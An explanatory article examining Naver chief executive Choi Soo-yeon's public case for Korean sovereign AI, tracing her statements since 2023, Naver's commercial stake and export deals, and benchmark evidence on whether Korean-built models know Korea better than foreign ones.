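# Choi Soo-yeon's public case for Korean sovereign AI

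## Who Choi Soo-yeon is and what sovereign AI means

Choi Soo-yeon (born 1981) is the chief executive of Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine. She is also a public advocate of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and change with its own data, infrastructure and people. People who use the term disagree about how much of this has to be domestic. Choi argues that countries need AI built on their own language, culture, data and infrastructure, and that Naver can supply it to Korea and to others. Her supporters and critics disagree about whether a Korean-built model serves Koreans better and whether it makes Korea less dependent on foreign firms. Naver sells what Choi recommends, which is a reason to check her claims against evidence from outside the company.

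### A lawyer at a search company

Choi Soo-yeon was a lawyer before she became Naver's chief executive in March 2022. According to the UN Global Compact, a corporate sustainability initiative whose board she joined, she practised corporate and merger law at the Korean firm Yulchon, took a master's degree at Harvard Law School in 2018 and rejoined Naver in 2019 to lead its global business. Gordon (2024), in *The CEO leading ‘Korea’s Google’ in its battle against Big Tech*, describes her as a caretaker whom Naver's board chose to steady a company in turmoil. A senior developer had died by suicide the year before her appointment, and a union inquiry found that executives had bullied him for years.

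In the remarks that Naver (2022) published on the day of her appointment, Choi promised to expand abroad and repair the company's culture. She mentioned AI once, in a list of Naver's businesses, and said nothing about sovereign AI. Naver reappointed her in March 2025, when its founder, Lee Hae-jin, returned as chairman. She still held the post on 30 September 2026, when Jo (2026) published *Naver offers Papago, Naver Works to support UNGC network*.

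Naver, the company she took over, is one of very few that have stayed ahead of Google in their home market without a government blocking Google. In September 2023, Gordon reports, Naver had 59% of the Korean search market and Google 31%, although Google's revenue was about 40 times Naver's. Naver's share had fallen from 79% in 2016 to 62.2% in 2022, according to a 2023 profile, Fortune's *Choi Soo-yeon*. It has since recovered to 62.86% for 2025 (Asia Economy's *Naver Achieves 63% Search Market Share*, 2026) and 66.34% for late April to mid-June 2026 (Financial News' *Naver's search market share tops 80% after AI search boost*, 2026), according to the research firm Internet Trend.

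Naver looks weaker when measured by monthly app users. In July 2026 Google's app had 47.02 million monthly users in Korea and Naver's had 46.84 million, the first time Google had led, according to The Korea Times' *Google surpasses Naver in monthly active users in Korea for 1st time* (2026). A monthly count includes anyone who opens an app once in the month, so these figures and the earlier ones can both be right. ChatGPT, which is rarely mentioned in arguments about search share, had 16.46 million.

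Choi told Gordon that the world was heading towards one or two search companies and one or two commerce companies, and that Naver "constantly fights against such a world and strives to preserve diversity." Naver's success in search is weaker evidence than it looks that local knowledge can beat scale, though it is easy to see why someone running Naver would draw that lesson from it. Bokyung Suh, an analyst at Bernstein Research whom Gordon interviewed, attributes that success to Naver's head start in tailoring a search engine to Korean tastes. Google arrived in 2000 with a bare page that Koreans didn't take to, and needed six years to change it. Naver had no such head start in language models, where OpenAI's GPT-3 came first.

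Naver's stake in the argument goes beyond search, which brought in 37% of its sales in 2023. It also owns large data centres in Chuncheon and Sejong, supercomputers, a cloud business and its own family of models. Kim Yu-won heads Naver Cloud, the subsidiary that builds the models and sells the cloud services. According to Naver's summary of a speech he gave in March 2025, he said this whole chain, from data centres to models, is what makes sovereign AI possible, and named the Bank of Korea and the state nuclear operator among the customers. Naver therefore earns more if institutions decide they need Korean AI, and loses if Koreans put their questions to a foreign chatbot instead of searching.

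### How a foundation model is made

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Naver began investing heavily in the field in autumn 2020, according to Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, a promotional account on a European Commission website. Naver unveiled its first foundation model, HyperCLOVA, in May 2021, ten months before Choi became chief executive. It had 204 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, against GPT-3's 175 billion. Korean made up 97% of its training data, which contained 6,500 times as much Korean as GPT-3's, partly because GPT-3's contained so little. Its successor, HyperCLOVA X, followed in August 2023.

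The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes how Naver Cloud's engineers built the successor, and most large language models are built in much the same way.

For data, Naver could draw on more than 20 years of posts from its blogs, forums and question-and-answer service. The engineers threw out repetitive, very short and hateful documents and removed personal details such as telephone numbers. Korean made up about one third of the final mix, down from 97% in 2021. Another third was other languages, mostly English, and the rest was computer code.

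A tokenizer then cuts the text into short pieces, called tokens. Running a model costs more the more tokens it processes, so the tokenizer affects what Koreans pay. Korean builds words by attaching particles and endings to a stem, and Naver designed its tokenizer around that. In the engineers' test on 1,000 Korean documents, the average document came to 676 tokens with Naver's tokenizer and 1,420 with that of OpenAI's GPT-4. On code, Naver's tokenizer produced more tokens than GPT-4's, 2,804 against 2,384.

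Pre-training comes next. The model predicts a missing token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the parameters. This repeats many times across the whole collection. The final parameters, called the model's weights, determine what the model does and fit in a file. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model, while everyone else has to rent access from someone who can.

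In the last stage, adaptation, HyperCLOVA X first trained on example answers written by people. People then ranked alternative answers, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, HyperCLOVA X trained to produce answers that the second model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point.

A developer can adapt a model that someone else pre-trained, so a press release could use "Korean AI" for models with different origins. Among the Korean-language models that Naver's engineers compared with their own, the developers of Polyglot-Ko trained it from scratch, while SOLAR's developers started from the weights of the French company Mistral and trained further on Korean text.

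### Where dependence comes in

An AI model depends on several layers of equipment and services. At a Seoul forum in October 2026, Naver Cloud executive Bae Sung-jun counted four layers, including the model itself: chips and power, data centres, cloud, and models with the services built on them. *컴퓨팅 주권은 소유 아닌 의사결정권* (roughly, "Computing sovereignty is the right to decide, not ownership"), 최's (2026) report on the talk, quotes him as conceding that practically no country can supply every layer with its own technology and capital.

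Chips are the hardest layer to bring under national control. According to Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, American firms design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Korea is therefore part of the supply chain but doesn't control it. Choi was already uneasy about this in 2024, when she told Gordon, "It's not healthy to rely on just one company," and confirmed with a smile that she meant the American chip designer Nvidia. Nvidia has since announced plans to buy about 4.5% of Naver, according to Fan (2026), in *Nvidia invests US$1B in Naver's sovereign AI push*.

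Bae argued that a data centre is easier, because a country with land, power and money can build one. He thinks cloud computing is harder, because sharing machines safely among many customers takes years of operating experience. Naver Cloud sells that experience, which is a reason to discount his point a little, though it has some merit. According to his slides, foreign providers held 62.1% of Korea's market for rented computing infrastructure in 2021.

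A country can also depend on foreigners for the model itself, whether for the training data, the weights, or access to a model that a foreign company runs on its own machines. Singh and Sengupta add that models need updates, corrections and links to other services, each of which can bring a foreign supplier back into a system that began as a domestic one. Keeping data inside the country doesn't prevent this. They note that a law can require local storage while a foreign company still manages the data.

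### Three meanings of sovereign AI

People who say "sovereign AI" may be talking about what a model knows, who made it, or who decides how it runs.

The first concern is knowledge, which is often where Korean dissatisfaction with foreign models begins. GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed, which contradicts Seoul's position. Yew, Creasey and colleagues report in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) that this answer helped prompt Korean efforts to build sovereign models. Naver's AI brand, CLOVA, has at times treated such knowledge as central. In *Sovereign AI, a crucial challenge of the AI era* (2024), it argued that the test of sovereign AI should be whether a country's models reflect its ethical and cultural norms, not whether the country can develop them with local technology. That test is convenient for a company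 hoping to sell models abroad, but it is also defensible, since a user who wants a correct answer about Korean inheritance law has little reason to care where the model's engineers live.

Sovereign AI can also mean AI that a country makes itself. When Naver launched HyperCLOVA in 2021, Jeong Seok-keun, the executive in charge, promised "technological independence from other global tech companies," referring to who builds the model. Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?* sets out Nvidia's standard definition: a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Under this definition, chips bought from Nvidia count towards a country's sovereignty because the country owns them.

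In his October 2026 talk, Bae defined sovereign AI as the ability to build, run and change the whole system according to decisions made at home, even if the chips or the model come from abroad. The talk was about this ability, not culture or origin. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of sovereignty that his definition could conflate: legal sovereignty, which is formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, and operational sovereignty, which is the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. For example, a ministry could hold every contract and still need an overseas supplier's help to fix a fault.

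The same system can meet one of these ideas of sovereignty and fail another. Suppose a hospital in Daegu downloads the weights of a foreign open model and runs it on its own servers to summarise patients' notes. The records never leave the building, Korean staff decide who may use the system and when to change it, and the foreign developer can't switch it off. The hospital does well if sovereignty means control, but it fails if the model must be Korean-made, because a foreign company chose the data and trained the weights. The hospital would have to test whether the model has enough knowledge of Korea. It may handle Korean clinical shorthand badly, though some further training on the hospital's own notes might fix that.

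In the opposite case, a second hospital rents a model that a Korean company trained from scratch, but the service runs on an American cloud provider's machines under that provider's terms. This hospital has a Korean-made model but much less control than the first.

김 (2024), in *소버린 AI 동향 및 R&D에 대한 시사점* (a survey by Kim Seong-min of ETRI, a state-funded research institute), would put the Daegu hospital at the lowest of three levels of sovereign AI. At that level, data stays in the country under national law, the model reflects local language and values, and a domestic operator may use foreign open models. At the second, domestic companies develop and run their own models. At the third, the state leads the development of AI for defence and public services. Kim argues for going beyond the first level because a foreign developer may change its terms. The copy in the hospital's basement would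 still work, but the hospital would have no right to the next version. How much that matters depends on how fast models improve and how many other developers release theirs for free.

Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, try to put all this on one scale. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), computing (C), control over models (M) and fit with local language and values (N), and add the scores up with weightings that sum to one:

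S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

Control over models also gets a bonus proportional to D × C, so money spent on models achieves less in a country that lacks either data or computing. The formula makes sovereignty a matter of degree, which seems right, but it can't be used to settle what sovereignty is, because governments choose the weightings. A government that cares mostly about language will set w_N high, while one that fears being cut off will set w_M and w_C high, so the two can score the same system quite differently even if they agree on the facts.

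### Who used the term first

The idea predates Choi's advocacy of it. Yew and colleagues trace one strand to Indigenous nations in Canada, which asserted rights over their own data in 1998, and another to a Chinese government paper on the internet in 2010. Naver called it "AI sovereignty" and promised it to Korea at the HyperCLOVA launch in May 2021, when Choi still worked in the company's global business division. Naver used the phrase again in June 2023 to promote the forthcoming HyperCLOVA X.

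Nvidia did more to spread the term "sovereign AI" around the world. On an earnings call in November 2023, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of "sovereign AI infrastructure" and told analysts that this market was a multi-billion-dollar opportunity, as The Stack reported. In February 2024 he told a summit in Dubai that every country needs to own the production of its intelligence, according to Caulfield in *NVIDIA CEO*. Yew and colleagues cite research that names Nvidia as one of the earliest and main promoters of the term. Nvidia dates its sovereign AI work to a programme from 2019, but it may have added the label later, and these sources don't establish who used the term first.

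In June 2024 Choi and Lee Hae-jin met Huang at Nvidia's headquarters, and the two companies pledged to work together on sovereign AI, as The Korea Times' *Naver, Nvidia discuss 'sovereign AI'* reported. Naver was already running its services on Nvidia's chips. Yew and colleagues worry about this kind of salesmanship because companies that sell sovereignty as a product get to define it. Their main targets are American firms, and Naver can fairly reply that in Korea it is the local alternative. It can't say the same in Saudi Arabia, where it is the foreign supplier and has been working with the oil company Saudi Aramco on an Arabic model.

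## What Choi has argued since 2023

In 2023 Choi argued for Korean AI mainly on commercial grounds. In 2024 she added arguments about culture and national independence, which she has since used to ask for government help and to sell AI to other countries.

### 2023: a model that understands Korea

On 21 August 2023, three days before Naver unveiled HyperCLOVA X, Choi told shareholders in a letter that generative AI was the company's fourth turning point, after search, mobile phones and online shopping. According to Asia Economy's *Opening a New Growth Era with HyperCLOVA X*, the letter was mostly about products. One of them, NeuroCloud, puts the servers that run the model inside a customer's data centre. Although NeuroCloud could have supported an argument about sovereignty, Naver was offering it as a way to keep data secure.

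In her keynote at DAN 23, the conference where Naver launched HyperCLOVA X, Choi gave three reasons to expect the company to do well: its experience in search, its data centres, and its data, which link a user's searches to purchases, bookings and map routes. The excerpts that Naver published mention a "broad understanding of Korea" once, in a list of strengths. She went further with reporters at the event, telling them that HyperCLOVA X was different because it understood natural Korean and "Korea's social context, laws, and systems," according to Asia Economy's *The Most Korean AI of Naver... "Won't Be Outdone by ChatGPT"*. She was vague about exports, saying that Naver was talking to partners she couldn't yet name. She also asked the government to let online platforms regulate themselves instead of setting rules in advance, a policy that would suit any large platform, Korean or foreign.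 Her reason was that generative AI was "a battle that transcends borders."

The warnings about dependence came from Choi's colleagues. In May 2023 Ha Jung-woo, who ran Naver's AI research centre, warned that even the state would struggle to manage companies like Microsoft and Google if Korea became "technologically dependent" on them (Asia Economy, 2023). At DAN 23, Sung Nak-ho of Naver Cloud said that businesses relying on OpenAI or Google would pay more for worse performance.

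No known record shows Choi herself using the phrase "sovereign AI" in 2023. The phrase does not appear in Naver's excerpts of the keynote, Naver's press release about the conference, or a newspaper report of her November earnings call, Daum's *Naver touts AI progress as earnings hit record high* (2023). Newspapers quote only parts of earnings calls, so she may have used it on one of those calls.

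### 2024: sovereignty enters the argument

At a government meeting on AI strategy on 19 January 2024, Choi came close to using the phrase "sovereign AI" when she promised that companies would work to secure "digital sovereignty." She also asked for "practical government support." She had just seen the CES electronics show, where even hardware makers seemed to her to be growing dependent on a few global companies. "AI feels like an additional front line," she said, according to Asia Economy (2024), which used AI translation for its English version.

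She also gave a new reason at that meeting, which was that generative AI reflects particular societies and cultures in its answers and will come to influence how people think and behave. This may be her most serious point, because it doesn't depend on foreign models making mistakes. A model could get every Korean date and statute right and still nudge millions of people towards the assumptions of the place where its developers trained it. She offered no evidence that models were doing this.

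Naver used the term in a press release of 6 March 2024 announcing its agreement with Saudi Aramco (Naver, 2024). Choi's own earliest known use came a month later, in an interview with Fortune. Gordon explained the term there as a model "tailored to an individual user," which fits a personal assistant better than a national model. Choi herself talked about groups, each of which would need a model that understood its particular traits. She spoke in Korean, and the translation may have blurred her meaning.

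In May an analyst asked how Naver could keep up with rivals that were spending far more on computing. Choi replied, according to Naver's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), that a model's performance doesn't rise in proportion to spending, and that general-purpose language models were becoming commodities, as Meta had shown by releasing Llama 3 for anyone to download. (An interpreter puts her answers on these calls into English, so the wording is not exactly hers.) She didn't mention sovereignty. Her reply helps her case because, if general ability is cheap, knowledge of Korea is what sets a model apart, and a company of Naver's size can afford to compete. It also hurts her case, because a Korean company could then download a foreign model and add the Korean knowledge without training anything from scratch.

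At the AI Seoul Summit that same month, Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, spoke for the company in the leaders' session and called for diverse models that respect each region's cultural values. Choi reached much the same conclusion in July, so the idea may have been his, or the company's, before it was hers. *Naver CEO affirms commitment to develop safe, sovereign AI* (Jie, 2024) reports that at a conference in Daejeon in early June, she listed sovereign AI, diversity and safety among the things Naver wanted to contribute to the world. She added that Naver could be "a new alternative" for countries that wanted an AI industry.

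### The argument from many answers

Choi made her fullest argument on 19 July 2024, on a panel at a business forum in Jeju. Naver's *CEO Choi Soo-yeon takes part in panel discussion* summarises what she said.

She began by saying that Naver's search engine puts the result closest to the user's question at the top but also lists documents with other points of view, and the user chooses among them. A chatbot composes a natural-sounding reply from its training data and presents it as the answer. As people move from search to chatbots, Choi expects them to see only one answer most of the time, picked by the AI. But, she said, "there is no one single answer to anything in the world." She argued that the world therefore needs a variety of models that understand the history and culture of different regions, and that Naver can help by supplying its technology to other countries.

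The premise about answers is false if taken literally, since many questions have exactly one. Choi's argument needs only the milder version she had given Gordon in April: "Not all questions in the world have a single correct answer." She was then defending the old-fashioned list of search links, and three months later she used the idea to argue for building national models.

The name of the sea between Korea and Japan is a good example of what worries her. Koreans call it the East Sea, and Asia Economy's *Only Sovereign AI Survives... Local Champions Succeed Globally* cites American AI's use of "Sea of Japan" as a typical complaint. A search can turn up pages that use either name, while a chatbot has to choose one or explain the dispute. If two or three companies supply most of the world's chatbots, their choices become the usual answer nearly everywhere, and their mistakes spread just as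 far. Developers working in different countries with different data are less likely to make the same mistake, which is a good reason to want more than a handful of them.

This argument is a weaker reason for every country to have its own model. If a Korean model gives the name "East Sea" and a Japanese one gives "Sea of Japan," someone in Busan who asks only the Korean model still gets one answer. Having different models in different countries doesn't restore the choice that Choi says search offers. A chatbot that gave both names and linked to its sources would restore it, wherever its developer was based.

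Naver's AI Briefing, which puts an AI-written summary at the top of some search pages, suggests that the loss of choice isn't inevitable. On an August 2025 call, transcribed in Alpha Spread's *Q2-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Choi reported that in sessions where the summary appeared, people searched more and clicked on 32% more content than in ordinary search. People may explore more when they ask the kind of question that brings up a summary, so the figure doesn't prove that the summary caused the increase. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a future in which users read one answer and stop.

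At Jeju Choi also described a recent conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia. She said they had agreed on the value of models that understand local language, culture and context, as opposed to a "foreigner-like AI model" that merely speaks many languages naturally. A fluent model could still be a poor guide to Korea, just as a foreigner can speak excellent Korean and not know how a *jeonse* lease works (the tenant hands over a very large deposit instead of monthly rent). But foreigners who stay long enough do learn about jeonse, and foreign models may learn such things too. Only tests of cultural knowledge can show how much they have learned. Naver has some influence over what they learn. Choi told investors in August 2025 that the company had begun to block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, from its blogs, forums and reviews. She presented this as protection for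 the people who write them, but it also withholds from foreign developers some of the text that could teach their models about Korea.

Choi was frank about the business motive. She told the Jeju audience that sovereign AI was "the answer to our intense contemplation regarding how NAVER should compete" with the global giants. The following month, Ha Jung-woo told MLex that Naver was pushing the concept as a business model (*South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*, 2024). This motive does not make Choi's argument wrong, and it is to her credit that she stated it publicly. But it may explain why she moves so quickly from the claim that people will see only one answer to the claim that countries need models Naver can help build, without considering cheaper remedies such as a chatbot that shows disagreement.

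Choi also used the term in more than one way in the Jeju talk. Naver's summary describes sovereign AI as a model that understands a place. But on the same panel she made a claim about who built the model, saying that Korea was practically the only Asian country apart from China to have built a large generative model around its own language "from scratch" and applied it across services, according to Asia Economy's *Collaborating with Various Companies to Expand the 'Global Sovereign AI' Ecosystem*.

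### From Paris to Tokyo

At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Choi and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, were the only business executives on a plenary panel about sustainable AI. She promised to "strengthen AI ecosystem diversity and provide global alternatives." The phrase "sovereign AI" doesn't appear in Naver's account, and her examples, a tool that colours in drawings for comic artists and AI that works out what a shopper wants, had little to do with nations. She mostly used "diversity" to mean a wide range of people making and selling things on Naver.

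Asia Economy's *Naver's Direction is 'On-Service AI'... Ensuring Tangible Change* reports that the following month Choi told shareholders Naver's direction was "On-Service AI," which means building AI into search, shopping and other existing services. Lee Hae-jin spoke about sovereign AI that month, according to KED Global's *Naver to build sovereign AI, says founder Lee after return*, as did Kim Yu-won in his speech on the whole chain from data centres to models. By August, Choi was telling investors much the same thing as Kim.

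An analyst on the August call asked whether Naver's sovereign AI strategy left room for alliances with big foreign companies. Choi saw no conflict and said Naver would use HyperCLOVA X alongside other global companies' models, picking whichever improved the service. She had already mentioned that Naver was using open-source models for some services. This approach is sensible for a search company, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a country needs its own models, since Naver finds other developers' models good enough for some of its work.

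Choi focused on data centres at the APEC CEO Summit, a meeting of Asia-Pacific business leaders in Gyeongju, on 29 October 2025. She called them the foundation of AI that benefits everyone and, according to Naver, asked for larger tax incentives, simpler administrative procedures and looser rules on where companies may build them. She also welcomed a special law that the government and the National Assembly were preparing, and said that the centres' power and environmental problems would need a joint effort. She linked her argument to culture through the name of Naver's data centres, GAK, which comes from Janggyeonggak, a historic archive at the Haeinsa temple. In the excerpts that Naver published, she said the company wanted each nation's culture to be part of the AI that future generations inherit.

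Choi is right that a country needs data centres to run models on its own soil, but her requests would help any company that builds them in Korea. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, spoke in the same session, and neither Naver's account nor Asia Economy's *AI Data Centers Are Essential for Building Full-Stack AI* (2025) mentions any preference for Korean owners. If Amazon used the same tax relief to build in Korea, the country would have more computing power but not necessarily more control over it. To connect data centres to sovereignty, Choi would need to add something like a rule that favours domestic operators for public work, and in these accounts she didn't propose one.

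Choi's keynote at Naver's next big conference, DAN 25, in November 2025 was titled *Beyond Connection, Expanding Experiences*. On a later earnings call, an analyst remembered the conference for Naver's plans for a shopping agent. In December, accepting a management award, Choi said she would keep technology from staying "in the hands of a select few or specific companies," according to Naver. Naver itself handles most Korean searches, so this standard is uncomfortable for the company.

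On 27 April 2026, at the SusHi Tech conference in Tokyo, she presented AI as social infrastructure that people rely on every day. She promised innovation for users, growth for small businesses and "the power to protect digital sovereignty" for nations, according to Asia Economy's *Connecting Society, People, and Technology with the Philosophy of Sovereign AI* (2026). Naver's examples included CareCall, which checks on elderly residents of the Japanese city of Izumo and helps the city respond to emergencies. Losing access to AI that does this kind of work would cause much more harm than a clumsy answer about history, which strengthens her case. But CareCall runs on Naver's HyperCLOVA X. Izumo may be well served if the model understands its older residents, but the city still depends on a foreign company for a service that vulnerable people use.

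### Selling sovereign AI abroad

At Jeju, Choi offered to use Naver's experience with a Korean-language model to help other countries secure sovereign AI. She expected demand from places where English isn't the main language. The pitch is reasonable because many governments want a model that suits their language but lack the engineers to build one, and Naver has built one for a language with far less training text than English. Naver is also neither American nor Chinese, which may matter to some buyers.

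In August 2024 Asia Economy called sovereign AI "a kind of niche strategy" and reported that the industry generally thought visible results were unlikely in the short term. By then Naver had signed memoranda of understanding, which don't usually oblige anyone to buy anything, with Aramco's digital subsidiary and with Converge, a Philippine internet provider. It had also held talks with Deutsche Telekom that produced no contract. In September it signed another memorandum, with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, covering an Arabic language model, according to Asia Economy's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin Towards Saudi Arabia... Building Arabic-Based LLM Team* (2024).

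The Saudi business that did bring in money began before Choi was using the term. In October 2023 Naver won a deal, worth $100 million according to KED Global, to build digital twins of Saudi cities, which are detailed virtual copies that planners can use to test changes before making them. Daum's *Naver's operating profit surges 27% in Q2* reported that Naver signed the first-phase contract in July 2024. Naver had finished the platforms for three cities by June 2025.

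On the February 2026 earnings call, Choi said that Naver's joint venture with a Saudi ministry had been earning revenue since the last quarter of 2025 from digital twins and a "super app," which combines many services in one. Speaking through an interpreter, she described this as "establishing a monetization reference for sovereign AI" (Naver, *Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026), meaning a paying customer that Naver can show to others.

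The sceptics of 2024 were right about the short term, though Naver now has sales. Those sales are of a map-based app and a virtual copy of a city, whereas Choi described at Jeju a model that understands a region's language and history. She didn't mention an Arabic model when she reported the sales. If digital twins count as sovereign AI, the term could cover almost any software that Naver sells to a government.

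Thailand looks closer to her original idea. In August 2025 Choi listed developing a "sovereign LLM" (large language model) there among Naver's projects, and in February 2026 she said work in Thailand was under way but gave no revenue figure. In Japan Naver has CareCall and LINE WORKS, a workplace messaging service that it says has led the country's business chat market for eight years. The success of LINE WORKS isn't evidence of demand for sovereign AI.

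These sales are small next to the rest of Naver. Its enterprise division, which sells to companies and governments, took in 587.8 billion won in 2025, about 5% of the company's 12.04 trillion won in revenue. Sovereign AI accounts for only part of that 5%, because the division also sells LINE WORKS subscriptions and rents out AI chips. The division was still losing money at the end of 2025, although the chip rentals had narrowed the loss.

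Choi has also linked exports to public funding at home. In June 2025 the South Korean government announced the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, a competition to fund domestically built foundation models. That August she told investors that taking part would help Naver build infrastructure and language models for Saudi Arabia and countries in Southeast Asia. She played down this benefit after the government eliminated Naver from the competition. Korean taxpayers might be happy to support an export industry, but that is a different purpose from making Korea less dependent.

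How much independence a foreign buyer gains would depend on the contract. Futurium's promotional account of HyperCLOVA X describes sovereign AI as letting a country or company own and control its data, but that description doesn't specify who holds the model's weights. A Thai ministry that only rented access would still depend on a foreign supplier, now Korean instead of American.

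## Whether a Korean-built model serves Koreans better

Supporters of Korean models, Choi among them, say that training on Korean text gives a model knowledge and judgement that foreign models lack. There is some evidence that AI models are weaker on Korean subjects. *KMMMU* (2026), a test of 3,466 Korean exam questions with images, found accuracy up to 13.43% lower on questions that needed specifically Korean knowledge, even for strong multilingual models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a broader case in 2024, saying that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history." Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) quote him in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* as an example of the view they test.

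Huang has a commercial interest in national AI projects. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) argue in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that a handful of American companies are on course to buy most of Nvidia's chips and that nearly all of them are trying to design their own. National projects give Nvidia other customers, whether or not the resulting models understand a country's history.

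Chae and colleagues at Seoul National University doubt that a model understands a country better because its developers live there. A large foreign model trains on so much text that it may learn a good deal about Korea even if nobody intends it to. They don't call national models useless. Small foreign models not trained on Korean did very badly on Korean questions, so somebody has to collect the Korean text, though it needn't be a Korean company.

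### Testing a model's Korean

Most of the standard tests are multiple-choice and scored by the percentage of right answers, so a model that guesses among four options gets about 25%. Researchers have often translated English tests into Korean, especially MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Translation can produce stilted Korean, and a translated question on American law still tests knowledge of American law. *KMMLU* (2024) instead uses 35,030 questions in 45 subjects, all from Korean exams.

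However, many of KMMLU's questions are technical and have the same answers in any country, so a model can do well while knowing little about Korea. The set also contained ambiguous questions and wrong answers. According to *KLEAR* (2026), a refined version called KMMLU-Redux has 2,587 questions, and KMMLU-Pro has 2,822 from licensing exams for 14 professions. Those professions include law and tax, where local knowledge matters a great deal.

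HAE-RAE and CLIcK test culture more directly. HAE-RAE covers Korean vocabulary, history, general knowledge and reading. CLIcK has 1,995 questions about Korean culture and language from official exams and teaching materials. For one question, the model must pick which of four festivals was not among the four major holidays of the Joseon dynasty (it was Chilseok). These tests measure knowledge better than judgement, since a model could get that right and still give bad advice about how much money to put in a condolence envelope.

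### What Korean developers report

In 2024 Naver's largest model scored 84.1 on the Korean benchmark HAE-RAE, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4, according to the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report*. Much of the lead came from vocabulary, as Naver's model scored 82.3 on loan words and GPT-4 scored 38.5. Naver's model was also ahead on Korean history, by 94.2 to 79.8, but the two were about level on reading comprehension and general knowledge. GPT-4 was well ahead on both English tests.

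Naver evaluated its own model on tests it had chosen. It had built one of them, KoBigBench, which was not public. The two models tied on that test, so Naver is unlikely to have biased it much in its own favor. But a developer can, without any dishonesty, adjust a model or the wording of its instructions until scores on familiar tests improve.

Naver's later reports leave GPT, Claude and Gemini out of their main Korean comparisons. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) compares its model with similar-sized ones from Alibaba and LG. Naver's model beat the best of Alibaba's by 11.6 points on HAE-RAE but by only 1.3 on Korean medical questions, and it lost narrowly on university entrance exam questions. This pattern makes sense, since medicine and mathematics are much the same everywhere. LG's EXAONE Deep, also built in Korea, scored below Alibaba's QwQ on both HAE-RAE and CLIcK. Korean origin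 is evidently not enough to guarantee a better score, and Naver's advantage may come from its two decades of blog and forum posts.

NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) shows how fragile such comparisons can be. It gives Alibaba's Qwen3-VL two scores on each Korean text test, such as 47.4 and, in brackets, 72.1 on KMMLU. Naver counted an answer as wrong whenever its software couldn't find it in the model's output, which may explain the difference. Naver's own model scored 71.3, well above the first figure but slightly below the second. According to the text, Naver's model also beat LG's EXAONE 4.0 on every Korean test except KoBALT, a test of grammar and usage, but in the table the exception is KMMLU.

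The strongest recent scores for a Korean model come from SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The company trained A.X K2 from scratch and compared it with foreign models whose weights anyone can download. A.X K2 led by about two points on culture and professional knowledge but trailed China's DeepSeek by about two on KoBALT.

| Developer's report | Test | Korean model | Best foreign model in the comparison |
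|---|---|---|---|
| *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report*, 2024 | HAE-RAE | 84.1 | 65.6 (GPT-4) |
| NAVER Cloud, 2025 | HAE-RAE | 87.8 | 76.2 (QwQ) |
| NAVER Cloud, 2025 | CLIcK | 80.1 | 73.6 (QwQ) |
| NAVER Cloud, 2026 | HAE-RAE | 87.4 | 72.9 (Qwen3-VL, higher score) |
| NAVER Cloud, 2026 | CLIcK | 75.2 | 72.3 (Qwen3-VL, higher score) |
| SK Telecom, 2026 | CLIcK | 91.6 | 89.6 (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
| SK Telecom, 2026 | KMMLU-Pro | 80.5 | 78.8 (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
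| SK Telecom, 2026 | KoBALT | 73.0 | 75.3 (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |

The reports used different methods, so scores from one can't reliably be compared with scores from another. Within each report, though, the Korean model usually scores higher on culture. A.X K2's two-point lead is small given that it has more than twice as many parameters as the DeepSeek model. A Korean choosing a chatbot would also want to know how these models compare with the latest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but SK Telecom doesn't include those either.

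### What outside researchers found

Chae and colleagues did include an American commercial model when they put 145 CLIcK questions on Korean society, history and popular culture to ten models, five times each. GPT-4o got 87.6% right and HyperCLOVA X 71.7%, although these subjects are supposed to favour a Korean model. Naver had reported 83.3% for its largest model on its own selection of CLIcK questions, which shows how much the selection, and perhaps the version of the model, can affect the score.

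The same study covered six countries. Alibaba's Qwen2 came first on Chinese questions, but a model built for Nordic languages scored 61% on Norwegian questions, compared with 95% for GPT-4o. Models averaged 77% in their home language and 65% in the others. With only ten models, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine if there were no home advantage.

These models date from 2024. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 300 questions about Korea, written for AI that can search the web. One question asks for the title of the thirteenth poem in the tenth collection by a poet whose work appeared in the June 2018 mock university entrance exam. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 137 of the 300 correctly, LG's K-EXAONE answered 31, and Naver's 32-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA X answered 7. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, answered 70, so size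 doesn't explain Naver's result. One of the researchers works at Naver Cloud, so hostility to Naver doesn't explain it either.

The scores reflect skill at searching as much as knowledge of Korea. Some models stopped searching too early or garbled their instructions to the search tool, and all of them had to use Perplexity's search service, not Naver's. Supporters can also point out that GPT-5.5, the best foreign model in the test, scores 84.4% on the original BrowseComp test and only 45.7% here, although the questions may not be equally difficult. So GPT-5.5 does seem to perform worse on questions about Korea. But the Korean models did much worse than GPT-5.5 on this test, and anyone who wanted an assistant to look things up would have been better off with GPT-5.5.

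### Knowledge and values

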